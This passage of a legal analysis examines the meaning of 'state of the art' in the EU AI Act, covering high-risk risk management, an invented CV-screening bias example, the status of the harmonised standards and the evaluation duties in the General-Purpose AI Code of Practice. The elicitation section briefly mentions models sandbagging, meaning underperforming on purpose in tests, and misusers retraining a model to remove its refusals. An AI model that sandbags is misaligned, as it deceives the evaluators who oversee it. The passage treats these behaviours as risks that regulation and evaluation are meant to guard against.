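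The ceiling reading has reasonable support in the text. Article 8(1) applies to Article 9 as well as to the other requirements. Article 9(3), as adopted in 2024, limits all of Article 9 to risks that the provider may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. According to Schuett, this limit came from the French presidency's proposal. A provider could argue that Article 9 doesn't cover a risk without an acknowledged remedy, because the provider can't reasonably mitigate it. Certifiers of medical devices already accept state-of-the-art measures as enough, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected the same for high-risk AI.

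The argument from Article 9(3) is weaker than it seems because the provision excludes few risks. Article 9 still covers risks that a provider can mitigate by providing information, and a clear warning to the deployer reduces most risks at least a little. If Article 9(3) excluded every risk that lacks an acknowledged remedy, providers would give the least attention to the least understood risks, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's aim of a high level of protection.

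The main argument for the floor reading is that if acknowledged measures always made the remaining risk acceptable, as the ceiling reading implies, lawmakers would have had no reason to require a separate judgement of whether it is. Schuett describes Article 9 as a backup. He reads the Act as assuming that some risks will remain even if a provider meets the other requirements, and Article 9 as requiring the provider to find these risks and reduce them further. The provider assesses a risk, takes measures, and assesses it again until it is acceptable. If the provider cannot make the risk acceptable, Schuett concludes, it must stop development and deployment. He acknowledges in a footnote that Article 9 does not state this duty explicitly and that he infers it from the logic of the process.

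Schuett wrote in 2022 that it was "probably also too early" for a generally acknowledged state of the art in AI risk management. He suggested emerging frameworks, such as the one from NIST, the US standards agency, as a starting point. If he was right, the ceiling reading would have had the odd result at the time that a provider could do almost nothing about a risk and still comply with Article 9, because there were no acknowledged measures to take. On the floor reading, the provider would still have had to meet the test of acceptable risk.

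The European Commission's standardisation request also fits the reading of the state of the art as a minimum. In a single sentence, it requires standards to take the state of the art into account and to ensure that systems "do not pose unacceptable risks" to important public interests. The second condition would be unnecessary if the state of the art were the limit of what is required.

Teichmann mostly takes the floor reading in his analysis of the adopted text, *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026). He writes that a provider should not deploy a system whose risk stays unacceptable even with state-of-the-art measures. In a later example about an electricity grid, however, he allows that a provider might defend a remaining risk as acceptable "until new solutions emerge" if no one knows how to solve the problem. These positions are compatible only if that defence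 is limited to risks that are tolerable anyway, such as the very rare outage in his example, but he doesn't state this limit.

On balance, the floor reading is the better interpretation, mainly because it gives every part of Article 9(5) a function. This reading does not oblige a provider to adopt any particular untested method. The provider can reduce the risk with other measures, such as closer human review, or restrict the intended purpose to uses where the risk is small. If these steps are not enough, it has to keep the system off the market.

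### Where risk reduction stops

Even if the state of the art is read as a floor, providers need to know when they have done enough. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued in 2023, before the Act's text was final, that the state of the art does not tell them. They called the term vague "to the point of being circular". The Commission tells standards bodies to write standards that conform to the state of the art, but those standards are also likely to determine what counts as the state of the art, so it is unclear which should be judged against the other.

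Fraser and Bello y Villarino were also concerned that if "state of the art" simply means good industry practice, smaller companies would probably copy the large technology companies, which change their practice for commercial reasons. In January 2023, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, to keep up with OpenAI. They objected that competition, rather than a judgement about the public interest, had moved the level, though they did not claim that the earlier level had been right. In their view, standards bodies are not an obvious remedy, because their members are mostly industry insiders with little experience of human rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has similarly argued that neither the Act nor its standards are likely to answer the legal and political questions that the requirements raise.

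The words "consolidated findings" partly address the charge of circularity. A practice with no evidence behind it does not qualify, however many companies share it, and evidence that a method works does not disappear when a large company stops using the method. The state of the art should therefore be harder to lower than Fraser and Bello y Villarino feared. But the later addition of "accepted as good practice" lets companies delay the acceptance of an expensive but well-proven method by not using it, so industry practice may be better able to keep the standard from rising than to lower it.

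The objection that a duty to reduce risk as far as possible has no stopping point is harder to answer, because it is always possible to add "*just one more*" measure, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino put it. They wanted the Act to require only reasonable measures, judged by how likely and how severe the harm is, what the precaution costs, and how much it reduces the system's usefulness. For example, a CV ranker that picks applicants at random has no gender bias, but it is useless for hiring.

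As a compromise, they suggested the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), under which a company may skip a precaution only if the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Some regulators and risk managers raise the threshold for gross disproportion as the danger grows, so a company facing a possible catastrophe has to spend far more per unit of risk than one facing a minor nuisance.

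Lawmakers did not write ALARP into the Act, but Teichmann thinks it is there in substance. He reads Article 9(5) as requiring providers to reduce risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits. Recital 64 supports this reading because it says measures should be proportionate and effective, as does Article 9(4), which requires an "appropriate balance" in implementing them. Caballero Cuevas likewise holds that proportionality should guide the assessment of compliance. However, the phrase "technically feasible" does not mention cost, and the Commission rejected ALARP for medical devices in 2010. A provider could probably persuade a court to apply some proportionality limit, because proportionality is a general principle of EU law. It would be riskier to assume that the limit is exactly "grossly disproportionate", a test from British safety law.

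A provider can use proportionality to judge when a further measure costs too much for what it achieves, but not to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino themselves accept that a system may still be too dangerous for the benefits it offers, even when a company has managed its risks as well as possible.

### A worked example: three measures against bias in CV screening

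Suppose a company builds a CV-screening tool on another company's language model and sells it to employers for ranking applicants to office jobs. The company instructs recruiters to review each ranking. The tool is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment. In internal tests on 1,000 men and 1,000 women with equivalent qualifications, the tool shortlists 300 men and 210 women. These figures are invented.

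The company has three candidate measures:

- **Measure A** compares the scores of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name and other signs of gender, and adjusts the tool's instructions and cut-off scores until the gap shrinks. Practitioners across the field treat it as routine. It raises the number of shortlisted women to 250.
- **Measure B** trains the model further, so that it gives the same score to CVs that differ only in signs of gender. Two independent teams have published peer-reviewed evidence that this works, but few vendors do it. Together with measure A, it raises the number to 285.
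- **Measure C** finds the part of the model's internal activity that represents gender and suppresses it while the tool ranks applicants. A single preprint, which no journal has reviewed, reports that it almost closed the gap in one other model.

Article 10 requires providers to examine data sets for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. Article 9 covers any remaining risks.

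| Measure | Ceiling reading | Floor reading |
|---|---|---|
| A: established | Required | Required |
| B: peer-reviewed, little used | Not required | Required if the remaining gap is unacceptable and the company has no other way to reduce it |
| C: preprint only | Not required | Not required by name, but the company may need it, or something like it, if nothing else makes the risk acceptable |

On the ceiling reading, the company can stop at 250. Measure B is supported by consolidated findings, or something close to them, but it is not accepted good practice. The Commission's 2022 draft did not require accepted good practice, so measure B would have had a better chance of counting under it. Even measure A only has to be taken into account, so the company could use an equally good alternative if it explained why.

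On the floor reading, the company must decide whether it is acceptable for women to have a one-sixth lower chance of reaching the shortlist than equally qualified men. The Act gives no number. Teichmann thinks remaining bias that causes systematic discrimination would probably be unacceptable, because it conflicts with a fundamental right. If that is correct, the company cannot sell the tool for this purpose at 250, and measure B is the obvious next step. It is much less clear whether 285 would be enough, and EU law on equal treatment in employment might prohibit the remaining difference even if the AI Act permits it.

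Measure C is not the state of the art under any definition that a court is likely to use for Article 8(1). The company may still try it, but the preprint alone provides little evidence about a different model, so the company would need its own tests to show that the method works in this tool and does not worsen the ranking in other ways.

A stricter version of the floor reading takes "technically feasible" literally. The company would have to use measure B because it works, even if 250 were already acceptable. It would also have to use measure C as soon as its own tests succeeded. This is the endless duty that Fraser and Bello y Villarino warned about. Schuett's account avoids it because a provider that finds a risk acceptable can document this decision and end the process. His version is more workable, but under it the instruction to reduce risks as far as feasible has little effect once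 a risk is acceptable.

Feasibility also depends on what the company can do with a model that it did not build. If the model's provider lets customers send requests but not change the model or see its internal activity, measures B and C are unavailable. Under Article 25(4), the help a supplier must agree to give depends on the generally acknowledged state of the art, so the company could hardly insist on help with measure C. On the ceiling reading, this has no consequences for the company. On the floor reading, the company might have to switch to a model that it can train. Further training would bring more duties, because Article 10 would then cover the company's training data as well as its test data.

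The answers can change after the tool goes on sale. Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's lifecycle, and Schuett regards one round during development and another before deployment as the minimum. If most vendors adopt measure B two years later and find that it works, it becomes part of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and even the ceiling reading would require it for a new tool. In its next round of risk management for the existing tool, the company would have to consider whether a gap it once defended as unavoidable is still acceptable.

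## Who fixes the state of the art for high-risk systems while the standards are unfinished?

The company with the CV-screening tool had to decide for itself which measures against bias the field accepts. Harmonised standards were meant to answer most such questions in advance. By December 2026 the Commission had accepted only one standard for this purpose, which concerns how a provider runs its organisation and covers none of the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

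### How a standard gets its legal effect

The process starts with a standardisation request. The European Commission sent one on AI to CEN and Cenelec in 2023, before the Act was final, and an amended one in 2025. The two bodies had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts, who write the drafts. In February 2026 the Commission told the EU's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law and point out problems early, but they don't draft or vote.

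Once the experts have a full draft, CEN and Cenelec open a public enquiry, in which any interested party can comment and the national bodies vote. The experts then revise the draft, and the national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote before publication.

At this point the standard has no legal effect under the Act. The Commission compares it with the Act and the request, using a checklist agreed with the standards bodies. Under the checklist, for example, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices and other people should be able to reproduce the tests. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and under Article 40 anyone who follows the standard then has the presumption of conformity. The European Parliament or a member state can later object that the standard falls short, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

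The Commission does not write the technical content of the standards. In its reply, it says it has no power to interfere with the substance as long as a standard follows the rules and matches the law. It can therefore refuse a weak standard but cannot rewrite it.

Under Article 41, the Commission may issue common specifications if the standards bodies refuse its request for standards, miss the deadline, depart from the request or deal insufficiently with fundamental rights. It may do so only if it has cited no suitable standard and expects none within a reasonable time. Common specifications also give a presumption of conformity, but unlike with standards, a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write any, but said that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished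 standards proved inadequate.

### Where the standards stand

Only EN 18286, on quality management, has completed this process. The formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its entry into force to 14 October. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) advertised the presumption of conformity in July, before the standard gave it.

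Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, has the fullest official list of the remaining standards. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft standard.

| Subject | Article of the Act | Number | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286:2026 | In the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Submitted to public enquiry, draft of May 2026 |
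| Data quality | 10 | prEN 18284 | Under development, July 2026 |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | Under development, July 2026 |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Submitted to public enquiry, May 2026 |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | Under development, July 2026 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | Under development, July 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | No general draft on the list; prEN 18281 covers the accuracy of computer vision | Under development, July 2026 |
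| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Under development, July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | Under development, July 2026 |

The risk-management draft of May 2026 still refers to prEN 18229-1 as a single standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, whereas the Luxembourg list gives it three parts. JTC 21 seems to have split the standard, so the same number may refer to a different subject in older summaries.

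### The delay

In May 2026 the logging draft reached a stage that its CEN-CENELEC catalogue entry, *prEN 18229-1*, lists as due in February 2025. The entry forecasts publication at the end of May 2027, six months before the high-risk duties start to apply. EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry to citation. At that pace, the logging and risk-management standards would be ready in mid-2027, but drafts that had not reached enquiry by the summer of 2026 could easily be unfinished when the duties start to apply.

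The JRC, the Commission's research centre, reported in 2024 that the experts were struggling to agree on which standards to write and what each should cover. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, gives as a reason that the Commission asked for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". If he is right, JTC 21 has to choose a practice in those areas rather than record one the field already accepts, and the field would then accept that practice because it is in the standard.

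In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of the standards. A draft that does well in the public enquiry can now skip the formal vote, and small groups of already active experts were to finish the drafts, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), JTC 21 will deal with comments on a fast-tracked draft only in the next version. A standard could therefore be published with faults that reviewers had already pointed out. The standards bodies stress that the measure is exceptional and temporary. Several members of JTC 21 warned that it could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. A standard that a minority pushed through would be poor evidence of what the field generally acknowledges.

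Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards were late. Another reason, according to Recital 2 of the amending law, *Regulation 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), was the late creation of national authorities and assessment procedures. The new dates are fixed, so if the standards are still missing in December 2027, the duties will apply without them.

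### What the risk-management draft requires

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), prEN 18228, is the draft standard most relevant to the dispute over acceptable risk. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and treats risk as the probability of a harm and its severity. Under the draft, the provider sets a policy and criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then identifies hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse and interaction with other AI systems, estimates the risks and compares them with the criteria. It reduces the risks in a set order of preference, tests the system, and judges the remaining risks individually and overall. After release, it continues to collect information and acts on the findings.

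In this process, the provider sets its own thresholds. The draft requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but, according to its scope clause, does not specify acceptable levels of risk.

In the invented CV example, 300 of 1,000 men reached the shortlist. One company might decide that women's chances must be at least four-fifths of men's, a rule of thumb from American employment law. With the routine measure A, 250 women reach the shortlist, 83% of the men's figure, so this company can stop. Another company might set the limit at 90% and so need the little-used measure B, which raises the ratio to 95%. If each can give evidence for its limit, both could follow the draft step by step and still sell tools with very different gaps between men and women. An annex covers objective evidence for such criteria, but it is informative, meaning that it gives guidance and sets no requirements.

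The introduction fits the floor reading of Article 9 better than the ceiling reading. In it, the provider takes the generally acknowledged state of the art into account when deciding whether the system is suitable for the market, so the state of the art informs the judgement about remaining risk but does not replace it. However, an introduction is weak authority, and the text may change after the enquiry.

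It is uncertain whether the Commission would accept the draft in this form. The draft lets each provider set its own limit, which is hard to reconcile with the checklist's requirement to leave no room for arbitrary choices. The draft also has clauses on management responsibilities and staff competence, while the checklist calls for requirements on the product's design and properties rather than on the company's competence or resources. But the Commission has already cited EN 18286, which is entirely about the company, and Article 9 itself requires a process. The Commission might ask for tighter rules on how providers justify their criteria and accept the remaining risk.

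None of the draft's clause or annex headings mentions alignment or language models. A provider that builds on a language model would follow the same steps as the maker of a simple scoring program, and the standard would require it to deal with misaligned behaviour only so far as that behaviour could harm somebody's health, safety or rights. The European drafts on the Luxembourg list likewise include none with language models in the title, though two are on computer vision. The international committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, is working on a standard for evaluating the accuracy of language-processing systems and on guidance about the risks of generative AI, but its documents give no presumption of conformity by themselves. According to ETUC, JTC 21's parent bodies postponed all new projects outside the Commission's request in September 2025 until the requested drafts had been through enquiry,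 so JTC 21 could not easily have filled the gap in the meantime.

### Who decides in the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The European Commission replied that, according to a March 2025 questionnaire, more than half of JTC 21's experts were independents or came from civil society, public authorities or academia. It added that industry still has a central role because the work requires its expertise and companies are the main users of standards.

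The figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from a questionnaire. The Commission concedes that it has no official statistics and that the committee's member list omits professional affiliations. The category "independents" could also include consultants with corporate clients, and Corporate Europe Observatory wanted such consultants to disclose their clients' interests. A headcount also would not show who has the time to attend meetings and write the text.

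Consumers, trade unions, environmental groups and small businesses each have a European organisation entitled to take part. According to slides by CEN-CENELEC (2026), these organisations are observers in technical committees and experts in working groups, and can comment at the enquiry and during the formal vote. The fast track removes the chance to comment during the vote. They still have some influence, as Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for the risk-management, quality-management and conformity-assessment standards, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. They also receive EU money for all their standards work, including €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions. The Commission acknowledges that the cost and length of the process remain obstacles.

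Companies can hold back a costly method by not using it. The committee's composition matters because they can also vote against the method through their national bodies, or argue in a working group that practitioners have not yet accepted it. That argument may be honest, which makes it hard to tell from obstruction.

### Fundamental rights

Engineers can agree on how to measure the gap between men and women on a shortlist, but they have no special authority to decide how large a gap the right to non-discrimination allows. A national or European court could find a practice unlawful even if every expert in JTC 21 had approved it.

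The draft on risk management deals with this in an informative annex, which covers how legal protection of fundamental rights varies and how to set criteria for interferences with them. JTC 21 is also preparing a technical report on assessing the impact on fundamental rights. In its defence, the European Commission points to its own review, the right of Parliament and member states to object, and the active participation of groups such as Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. These safeguards help less against a standard that leaves the decision to the provider than against one that gets the law wrong, since the former may contain no incorrect statement to object to. The clearest remedy is Article 41, which lets the Commission write common specifications where standards neglect fundamental rights, but the Commission had not planned to use it.

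### The courts on harmonised standards

In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016), a dispute over crushed rock used in a Dublin building, the Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it, and that the Court can therefore interpret it. The draft risk-management standard uses the phrase "generally acknowledged state of the art". If the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the Court could have to interpret the phrase there as well as in Article 8(1).

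The Court also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the rock met the quality required by sales law. By analogy, an employer could sue the seller of a CV-screening tool over a defect even if the seller had followed every standard. Under the AI Act itself, an authority can find that a system breaches a requirement despite the presumption, and Article 79 lists shortcomings in the harmonised standards among the possible causes.

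In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect commercial interests. In 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to read the law that affects them. The Commission reads the judgment narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited, so drafts, minutes and lists of experts can stay confidential.

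In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman points out that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants. In November, the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The minutes would be useful evidence in a dispute about the state of the art, since they could show whether the experts left out a measure because it did not work, because it was too new, or because companies found it expensive.

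### Standards that age

The Commission cites a particular edition of a standard, but the state of the art in Article 8(1) keeps changing. A provider that follows the cited edition can therefore keep the presumption of conformity after the methods in it have become outdated. An authority can try to rebut the presumption, and member states can ask the Commission to withdraw the citation, but both take time. To address this, JTC 21 starts work on the next version immediately after publication.

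Process standards go out of date slowly because they contain few technical measures. Advice such as "compare the risks with your criteria" will still be sound in ten years, but a provider that wants to know which bias test to use will find little in these standards. A detailed standard would be more helpful at first but would go out of date sooner.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a reform of the whole standardisation system. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) reports that it would introduce binding deadlines and cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four. Four years is about the time that has passed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026) adds that companies could use some interim results to demonstrate conformity before a standard is finished.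 Parliament and the Council still have to agree to the reform.

### What a provider can use in the meantime

A company that designs a high-risk system now can follow EN 18286 and claim the presumption of conformity for its quality management. For Articles 9 to 15, it has to assemble its own evidence. The draft standards are a sensible starting point because they show the direction the experts are taking, but prEN 18228, according to its cover, is not a European Standard and may change without notice.

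Published international standards are firmer evidence of consolidated findings. ISO/IEC TS 12791, from 2024, covers unwanted bias in classification and regression, and the ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. But a published standard may not meet the Act's requirements. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, and found it unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and its objective differ from the Act's. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 would therefore need to do more to comply with that article.

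Where no standard fits, the provider can rely on published research, common practice and its own tests, but must then show that these meet the legal requirements. Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an* notes that this is true of the European system generally. The CV-screening company should therefore record which measures it considered, what evidence it had for each, and why it went no further.

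The lack of standards also affects who checks some systems before they go on sale. Under Article 43, most providers of Annex III systems assess their own products whether or not standards exist, so the CV-screening company's judgement of the state of the art stands until an authority or a court questions it. Providers of biometric systems may assess their own products only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise an independent body has to assess the system, and that body will be the first outsider to judge what the state of the art requires.

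## What must providers of the most advanced models do to evaluate at the state of the art?

Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk have no harmonised standard either, and none of the drafts on the Luxembourg list covers Article 55. Unlike the makers of high-risk systems, they have had to comply since August 2025. They do have the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose Safety and Security chapter defines "state of the art" much more strictly than the Commission's standardisation request does.

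### The evaluation duty

Under Article 55(1)(a), these providers must evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", in which testers try to make the model do harm, as an attacker would, so that the provider can identify and mitigate systemic risks. A protocol is a written procedure that might set the tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring. Tools include test sets and the software that runs them.

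"In accordance with" in Article 55(1) leaves less room than "taking into account" in Article 8(1). Under Article 8(1), the maker of a CV-screening tool may depart from an accepted method if it has a good reason. Article 55 has no similar allowance, so a provider that prefers its own method must show that this method also reflects the state of the art. The standard applies to the protocols and tools, not to the model's results. A provider whose model shows alarming capabilities in a state-of-the-art test has still complied with point (a), and point (b) covers what it must do about the result.

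The duty includes documentation, so a provider that did adversarial testing on its model but kept no records would be in breach, however good the testing was.

### Standardised and state of the art at once

How far "standardised" conflicts with "state of the art" depends on what "standardised" means. If it meant that a standards body had adopted the protocol, no provider could have complied since August 2025, because no such standard has existed for these models. A court would avoid a reading that makes a duty impossible to perform. The wording also counts against this reading, since lawmakers wrote "harmonised standard" in Article 55(2) when they meant a formal one.

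"Standardised" could also mean that providers generally run the protocol in the same way, which would let the AI Office compare models. But tests usually take time to become common, and by then researchers may have built better ones. Public tests also become less reliable because their questions end up in the training data for later models. Adversarial testing is even harder to standardise, since good testers try things that nobody has written down.

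The most workable reading of "standardised" is that the protocol is fixed and documented well enough for other people to repeat it. A provider could then standardise a new protocol the same week it invents it. But ten providers might use ten different protocols, and the AI Office would struggle to compare their results.

The Code seems to reflect something close to this reading. The evaluation rules in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* omit the word "standardised" and require signatories, the companies that sign the Code, to make their evaluations rigorous in three respects. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test setting, for example because the test data did not leak into training. External validity means the result is a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means other researchers can get consistent results from the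 same data, code and conditions. A signatory can show reproducibility by using a technical evaluation standard, but it can also rely on peer review or give its code and data to the AI Office.

Signatories must also do open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. This would be hard to fit under a strict definition of a standardised protocol, but Article 55 requires standardised protocols and adversarial testing in the same sentence, so lawmakers must have thought the two compatible.

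The Act requires evaluation protocols to be "standardised", which should stop a provider from inventing a test that favours its own model. They must also reflect the state of the art, which should stop it from relying on an old benchmark that every model passes. A provider that has not signed the Code and runs only the common benchmarks could argue that it is closer to the letter of the Act than a signatory that uses its own test, but it would be neglecting the second requirement. Reproducibility guards fairly well against tests that favour the provider's model, provided that an outsider actually tries to reproduce the result.

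### The duties without the phrase

Article 55 uses "state of the art" only in point (a), as the text on activeMind.legal shows. Point (b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but sets no level of quality. Under point (c), they must track and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Point (d) requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

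Article 55(1)(b) does not mention the state of the art, whereas Article 8(1) applies it to every requirement for high-risk systems, including the reduction of risk. The AI Office therefore cannot argue from the wording of point (b) that a provider had to adopt a particular advanced safeguard. But the provider cannot easily argue, as it could under the high-risk rules, that a risk is acceptable once it has done everything the state of the art offers.

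The boundary between points (a) and (b) is not obvious, because testing a model is also a way of assessing risk. A sensible division is that point (a) covers the tests and point (b) covers what the provider concludes from them. A provider might test a model very well and find that it can write working attack software, but badly underestimate how many criminals would use it. The Act's state-of-the-art standard would not clearly apply to that mistake.

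The 2026 amendment offers a clue to what "adequate" means in point (d). Recital 12 of the amending regulation explains the safeguards mentioned in the new ban on non-consensual sexual images. It treats them as adequate if they "align with the state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The standard in the ban is therefore at least as strict as the state of the art. This is only an analogy for Article 55, since the recital concerns another provision and lawmakers wrote it two years later. If it carries over, the absence of "state of the art" from point (d) makes little difference.

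In the Code, the commitment on "adequate" cybersecurity is more concrete than the commitments on state-of-the-art testing. A signatory must plan for attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. An appendix lists measures such as encryption with at least 256-bit security for the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model. Signatories can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. Inspectors can check encryption much more quickly than they can settle whether a test was at the forefront.

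### Best practice, state of the art and appropriate

The chapter's glossary ranks methods through three definitions:

| Term | Definition in the Code's glossary |
|---|---|
| Best practice | Processes and methods "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as those that "best assess and mitigate systemic risks at any given point in time" |
| State of the art | The "forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", which lies beyond best practice |
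| Appropriate | "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, through best practice, the state of the art, or "more innovative" methods that "go beyond the state of the art" |

Best practice depends on what providers accept. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, so a few companies decide what counts as best practice. If they reject a test that university researchers and government testers all prefer, it is not best practice. It could still be the state of the art, because the definition of that term doesn't require acceptance.

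The Code's definition of the state of the art does not require maturity either. The standardisation request requires consolidated findings and accepted good practice, while the Code requires only a place at the "forefront". Under the Code, the six-month-old laboratory method from the earlier comparison of European laws would have a good chance of counting. The closest older standard is the German *Stand der Technik*, which does not depend on general recognition. Since the Code's definition also covers research, it comes close to the state of science and technology that German law applied to nuclear reactors. Somebody still has to judge that a new method works better than earlier ones before it counts as being at the forefront, and the glossary contains no test for that.

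"Appropriate" is the loosest of the three terms, since a signatory can meet it at any level as long as the measure is suitable and necessary. These two conditions come from the usual EU test of proportionality. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also lists among its drafting principles that a measure must not impose an excessive burden, but the glossary leaves this condition out. A signatory would therefore find it hard to argue from the definition that a measure was too expensive to be appropriate. It could instead cite the chapter's recitals, under which measures should be proportionate to the risk and smaller companies should have simpler ways to comply.

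### One phrase at two levels

The Code defines "state of the art" more strictly than the standardisation request does, so a method that is state of the art for a CV-screening tool would be at most best practice, and possibly less, for the language model the tool is built on.

Suppose a company sells a recruitment assistant based on its own frontier model. Once the high-risk rules apply, it must test the assistant for gender bias with methods that the field accepts. If it has signed the Code, it must also use the best methods anybody has to test whether the model can help criminals attack power stations. The AI Office may supervise both the assistant and the model, and would then have to use "state of the art" in two senses in the same inspection.

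The difference in level is defensible because the systemic risks in the Code include chemical and nuclear weapons and the loss of human control over a model, and the companies concerned can generally afford better testing than a small software firm. Article 55 also omits "generally acknowledged", which gives the difference some support. But the request's definition formally governs only the standards, and the Code's glossary applies only to terms in its own chapter. A court might well decide that lawmakers meant the same thing each time they used the phrase, and it could cite the word "standardised" as a sign that Article 55 does not require methods found only in very recent preprints. That would be a lower standard than the Code's, though probably still higher than common practice among ordinary software companies.

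### Where signatories must reach the forefront

The chapter requires the state of the art for some tasks and uses a looser term for others. The Safety and Security Framework in the table is the document in which a signatory describes how it manages systemic risks.

| Task | Level | Place in the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and updating the Framework | State of the art; "at least" that when updating | Commitment 1, Measures 1.1 and 1.3 |
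| Full model evaluations | At least state of the art | Measure 3.2 |
| Elicitation | At least state of the art | Appendix 3.2 |
| Modelling how a risk could lead to harm | At least state of the art | Measure 3.3 |
| Estimating probability and severity | At least state of the art | Measure 3.4 |
| Testing whether safety mitigations work | At least state of the art | Appendix 3.3 |
| Benchmarks to show that a model is no riskier than an earlier one | At least state of the art | Appendix 2.2 |
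| Writing risk scenarios | Appropriate | Measure 2.2 |
| Gathering general information about a risk | Appropriate | Measure 3.1 |
| Monitoring after release | Appropriate | Measure 3.5 |
| Setting risk tiers | Appropriate | Measure 4.1 |
| Safety mitigations | Appropriate | Commitment 5 |
| Cybersecurity | Adequate overall, with appropriate measures | Commitment 6 |
| Access, time, computing power and staff for evaluators | Adequate or appropriate | Appendix 3.4 |
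| Handling serious incidents | Appropriate | Commitment 9 |

Most of the tasks at the higher level involve assessing how dangerous a model is, while most of the steps that make it less dangerous are at the lower level. Article 55 has a similar split between points (a) and (b). But the Code's drafters went beyond the Act's wording by applying the state-of-the-art standard to risk modelling and risk estimation, which fall more naturally under point (b). A company that hasn't signed the Code could reasonably object to that standard for those two tasks.

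The forefront standard probably has the most practical effect on elicitation. A model may do badly in a test because it refuses to answer, lacks the right software, or has only one attempt. It may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Signatories must use techniques that minimise these problems, such as further training, better prompts, more computing time and extra tools. At a minimum, their elicitation must match what misusers in the relevant scenario could do and how people are likely to use the model. If criminals could download a model and retrain it to stop refusing, a test that accepts its refusals does not measure what they could do with it.

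The lighter checks that signatories run during development, at points they choose, do not have to meet this standard or follow the detailed evaluation rules. Signatories must complete the full process at least before release, and again when certain changes undermine the earlier conclusions. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody suitable.

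Article 55 of the Act requires adversarial testing, but Measure 3.2 of the Code lists it only as an example, alongside other methods such as question sets and simulations. A signatory that relied on Measure 3.2 alone could choose other methods and fall short of the Act.

The European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* page says the chapter outlines "concrete state-of-the-art" practices. For evaluation, this is only partly true, because the chapter identifies the tasks for which signatories need the best methods and lists kinds of method, but does not name any test that is currently at the forefront. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the chapter as a minimum standard of practice, which seems the better description. A list of named tests would have helped providers in 2025 but would probably be out of date by now.

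### When less will do

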